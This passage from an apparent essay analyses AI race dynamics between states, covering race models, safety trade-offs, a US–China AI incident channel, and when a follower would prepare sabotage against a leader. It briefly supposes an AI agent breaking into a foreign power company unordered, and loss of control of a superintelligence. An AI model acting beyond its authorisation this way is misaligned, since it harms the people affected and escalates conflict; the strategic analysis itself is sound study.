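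Whether followers gamble like this depends on how hostile the rivals are. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that when rivals are only moderately hostile, or the follower is weak, the follower doesn't use a risky technology until it has caught up. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise an earlier version of this work as finding that a wider gap increases the danger between bitter rivals and reduces it between milder ones. A leader can therefore make itself safer by keeping its lead small or by becoming less threatening, and becoming less threatening doesn't reduce its lead.

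Governments can also take over private projects. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the American government ownership of the country's fissionable material and nearly all the plants that made it. A government could also give one company its competitors' computing power, as in *AI 2027*, so that the company needs a smaller software advantage over everyone else. Such a takeover could be slow or fail. When Truman seized the steel mills in 1952, the Supreme Court ruled against him within two months.

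Weaker states might form a coalition against the leader. Some of them have more influence over AI than the quality of their own models would imply, because the leading projects depend on Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese chip factories. A coalition that cut off this supply could slow the leader without using force, but the leader would try to buy off individual members. Rendall and colleagues worry that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. A Chinese blockade of the island would hurt American AI companies without touching American territory. Beijing might therefore consider it less dangerous than bombing data centres, but it could still lead to open war between China and the United States.

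Bargaining is the least violent response, but the commitment problem affects it too. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous atomic activities under an international authority. The United States would have given up its bombs only once the system was working, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned first, so each side was asking the other to take the bigger risk.

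A deal on safety research may be easier to reach. No country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so the leader can share some methods of control without weakening itself. Rendall et al. cite a Cold War example, in which the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

### The US–China channel

The United States and China now have an official way to talk about such dangers. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two governments planned to hold their next exchange no later than November. According to the American account, both sides had accepted the term "super intelligence",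 but the Chinese statement a day later called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as reported in The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

The incident channel could prevent some accidental wars. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, Washington could tell Beijing within hours that nobody had ordered the break-in. Beijing might not believe this, but it would have the explanation before deciding how to respond. The closest precedent is the hotline Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis.

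A channel for messages doesn't solve the commitment problem, because neither side has agreed to limit anything or let the other inspect its projects. The day after the announcement, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to the Associated Press. In early October, Gizmodo reported that he had chosen Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to limit nuclear missiles nine years after they set up their hotline, and a fast takeoff might not allow that much time.

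### Racing for a prize that may not exist

States act on what they believe about the prize. Fear of a German atomic bomb drove the early American effort, although Germany was never close to building one. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail.

Formal race models show how such beliefs affect safety. In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, two states each have a research capability x and choose a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a state down, so its performance is k = x − s. The first state's chance of winning is

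1/(1 + e^(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

where m is the decisiveness of the race, meaning how reliably better performance leads to victory. With a performance lead of 0.2, a state has a 55% chance of winning if m is 1, 77% if m is 6, and almost 100% if m is 50. The winner then uses the technology, with a probability s of doing so safely. Otherwise there is a disaster and both states get nothing. A safe winner gets 1, and the loser gets 1 − η, where η measures how bad it is to lose.

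The winner-take-all assumption corresponds to an η close to 1. When m is extremely high and the states know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead in capability divided by η, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose the lead is 0.3 and η is also 0.3, meaning that losing is not so bad. A leader that understands this chooses full safety. If both states wrongly believe that η is 0.9, the leader chooses a safety level of only 0.33, and the chance of disaster is 67%. That is the same chance as if η really were 0.9, because the states make the same choices.

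This extreme case matches an earlier model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, "Racing to the Precipice" (2016), in which the state with the better performance always wins. They found that knowing a rival's position can make a race between bitter enemies more dangerous. Emery-Xu et al. find that this holds only in highly decisive races. If states learn that they are far apart, the leader can be careful and the follower has little reason to skimp on safety, but if they learn that they are close, both skimp. In one set of results, with η at 0.9, public knowledge is safer when m is below about 6 and more dangerous above it. Emery-Xu et al. also find that disaster becomes more likely if the loser's mistakes can cause it too, which seems realistic for AI.

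The historical examples fit the model fairly well. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping the United States would give up. Without reliable information, the Americans built faster, and by 1961 they had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four. The United States also sped up when the launch of Sputnik made it obvious that the Soviet Union was ahead in a close race. South Africa kept its nuclear programme secret and built six bombs without setting off a race. This example is less convincing because it is hard to say whom South Africa would have been racing.

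The model leaves out attacks, sabotage and agreements, so it can't predict whether a race will end in war. It does give some reason for caution about openness. If the United States and China used their new channel to compare capabilities, they might be reassured, or they might discover that they were almost level and speed up. Reassurance is more likely if they don't think a small lead would decide the outcome.

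Whether states can cooperate also depends on what each expects the other to do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the usual case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma. If neither state races, each gets 3 points, and if both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0, so racing is better whatever the other does. Suppose, however, that any race, even by one state, creates dangers that take 2 points from both states. A lone racer then gets 2 points instead of the 3 it would get by holding back, so a state that trusts its rival to hold back should do the same. If it expects the rival to race, it should still race. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) similarly finds that shared risks such as misuse and loss of control could create conditions for cooperation.

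Persuading leaders that the danger is shared would help only if they also trusted each other to hold back. Rendall and colleagues think that China is not obviously racing to superintelligence now, and that American talk of a race could push it into one.

### Rivals who don't wait

People who write scenarios about a runaway AI often describe the leader's progress in detail but show its rivals doing nothing until they have lost. A simple way to avoid this error is to ask at each stage what each rival knows, what it can still do and how long that would take.

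Suppose growth is accelerating with r = 2, the leader is four months ahead, and a follower needs three months to prepare effective sabotage.

| Months before the leader's asymptote | Capability ratio when the follower starts preparing | Capability ratio when it acts |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.33 | 1.44 |
| 6 | 1.67 | 2.33 |
| 4 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 2.33 | Too late |

If the follower waits for convincing evidence, such as a ratio of 3, it will have missed its chance. A follower that understands this will prepare when the ratio is well below 2, on evidence that might also fit an ordinary lead. A leader that also understands this will hide its progress, which makes the follower more suspicious, or protect its data centres, which gives the follower a reason to attack before the work is finished.
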